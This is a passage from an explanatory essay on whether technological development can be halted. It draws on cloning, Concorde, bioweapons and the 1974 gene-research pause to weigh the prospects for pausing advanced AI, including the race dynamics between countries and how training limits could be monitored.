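Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a choice not to proceed. Human cloning is the clearest example. In 1997 Scottish researchers announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell and the only lamb born from 277 attempts. A Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, which makes human cloning look feasible, but there is no confirmed case of a cloned child.

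Law only partly explains the restraint on human cloning. Many countries ban it, but the United Nations' 2005 declaration against it is not binding, and the United States never passed a federal ban. Doctors also feared that most attempts would end in miscarriage or deformity, and infertile couples had other treatments. Cloning babies would give a country no military or economic advantage, so countries gave up very little by refraining.

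Supersonic passenger flight offered more, but not enough to cover its costs. Concorde flew passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 entered airline service. Each carried about 100 people and burned far more fuel per passenger than an ordinary airliner. The sonic boom also confined Concorde mostly to ocean routes, and the United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973. Air forces kept their supersonic aircraft because speed gives them an advantage over an enemy. The civil restraint may be temporary. In 2025 the American company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound, and President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

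Biological weapons are a harder test, because a government might expect to gain from cheating. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them, which had no system of inspections, and then secretly built the largest programme in history. Genetic engineers had more success in 1974, when leading researchers asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they had agreed on safety rules. Scientists generally complied, but the field was small and the pause lasted only until a conference at Asilomar in California the following year.

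Advanced AI resembles the harder cases. Companies and armies expect to gain a great deal from it, and nobody has a substitute for it.

### Pausing advanced AI

In March 2023 the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading laboratories carried on. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI.

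Companies have promised something weaker. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them voluntarily agreed to set their own limits on the risk they would accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk within those limits. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025. A California law signed in September 2025 requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law names a level of ability at which development must stop.

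A short pause would barely delay the growth Hanson forecasts. If all growth stopped for ten years, 17 doublings of world product at his 2012 rate would take 265 years instead of 255. To prevent that growth, restraint would have to last for generations and cover more than AI, unless a falling population had already removed the other sources of growth.

The usual objection is that competition makes even a short pause impossible. Suppose two countries would both rather pause together than race together, but each would do better by racing, whatever the other did. A promise to pause would then be worthless unless someone could enforce it.

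Supporters of a pause reply that the objection holds only if the winner can control what it builds. A country that expects to lose control of its own system has no reason to race alone, so it will prefer to pause if it trusts its rival to do the same. Inspections could provide that trust. This reply is strong for governments that think the danger is large, but a government that accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 1 per cent may still prefer to race.

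Inspectors could monitor limits on training because the largest models need enormous data centres, and makers of the most advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips required to reach a given level of performance, recently by a factor of about six each year. A lasting agreement would therefore have to tighten its limits every year or restrict research on algorithms, which a small team can do almost anywhere.
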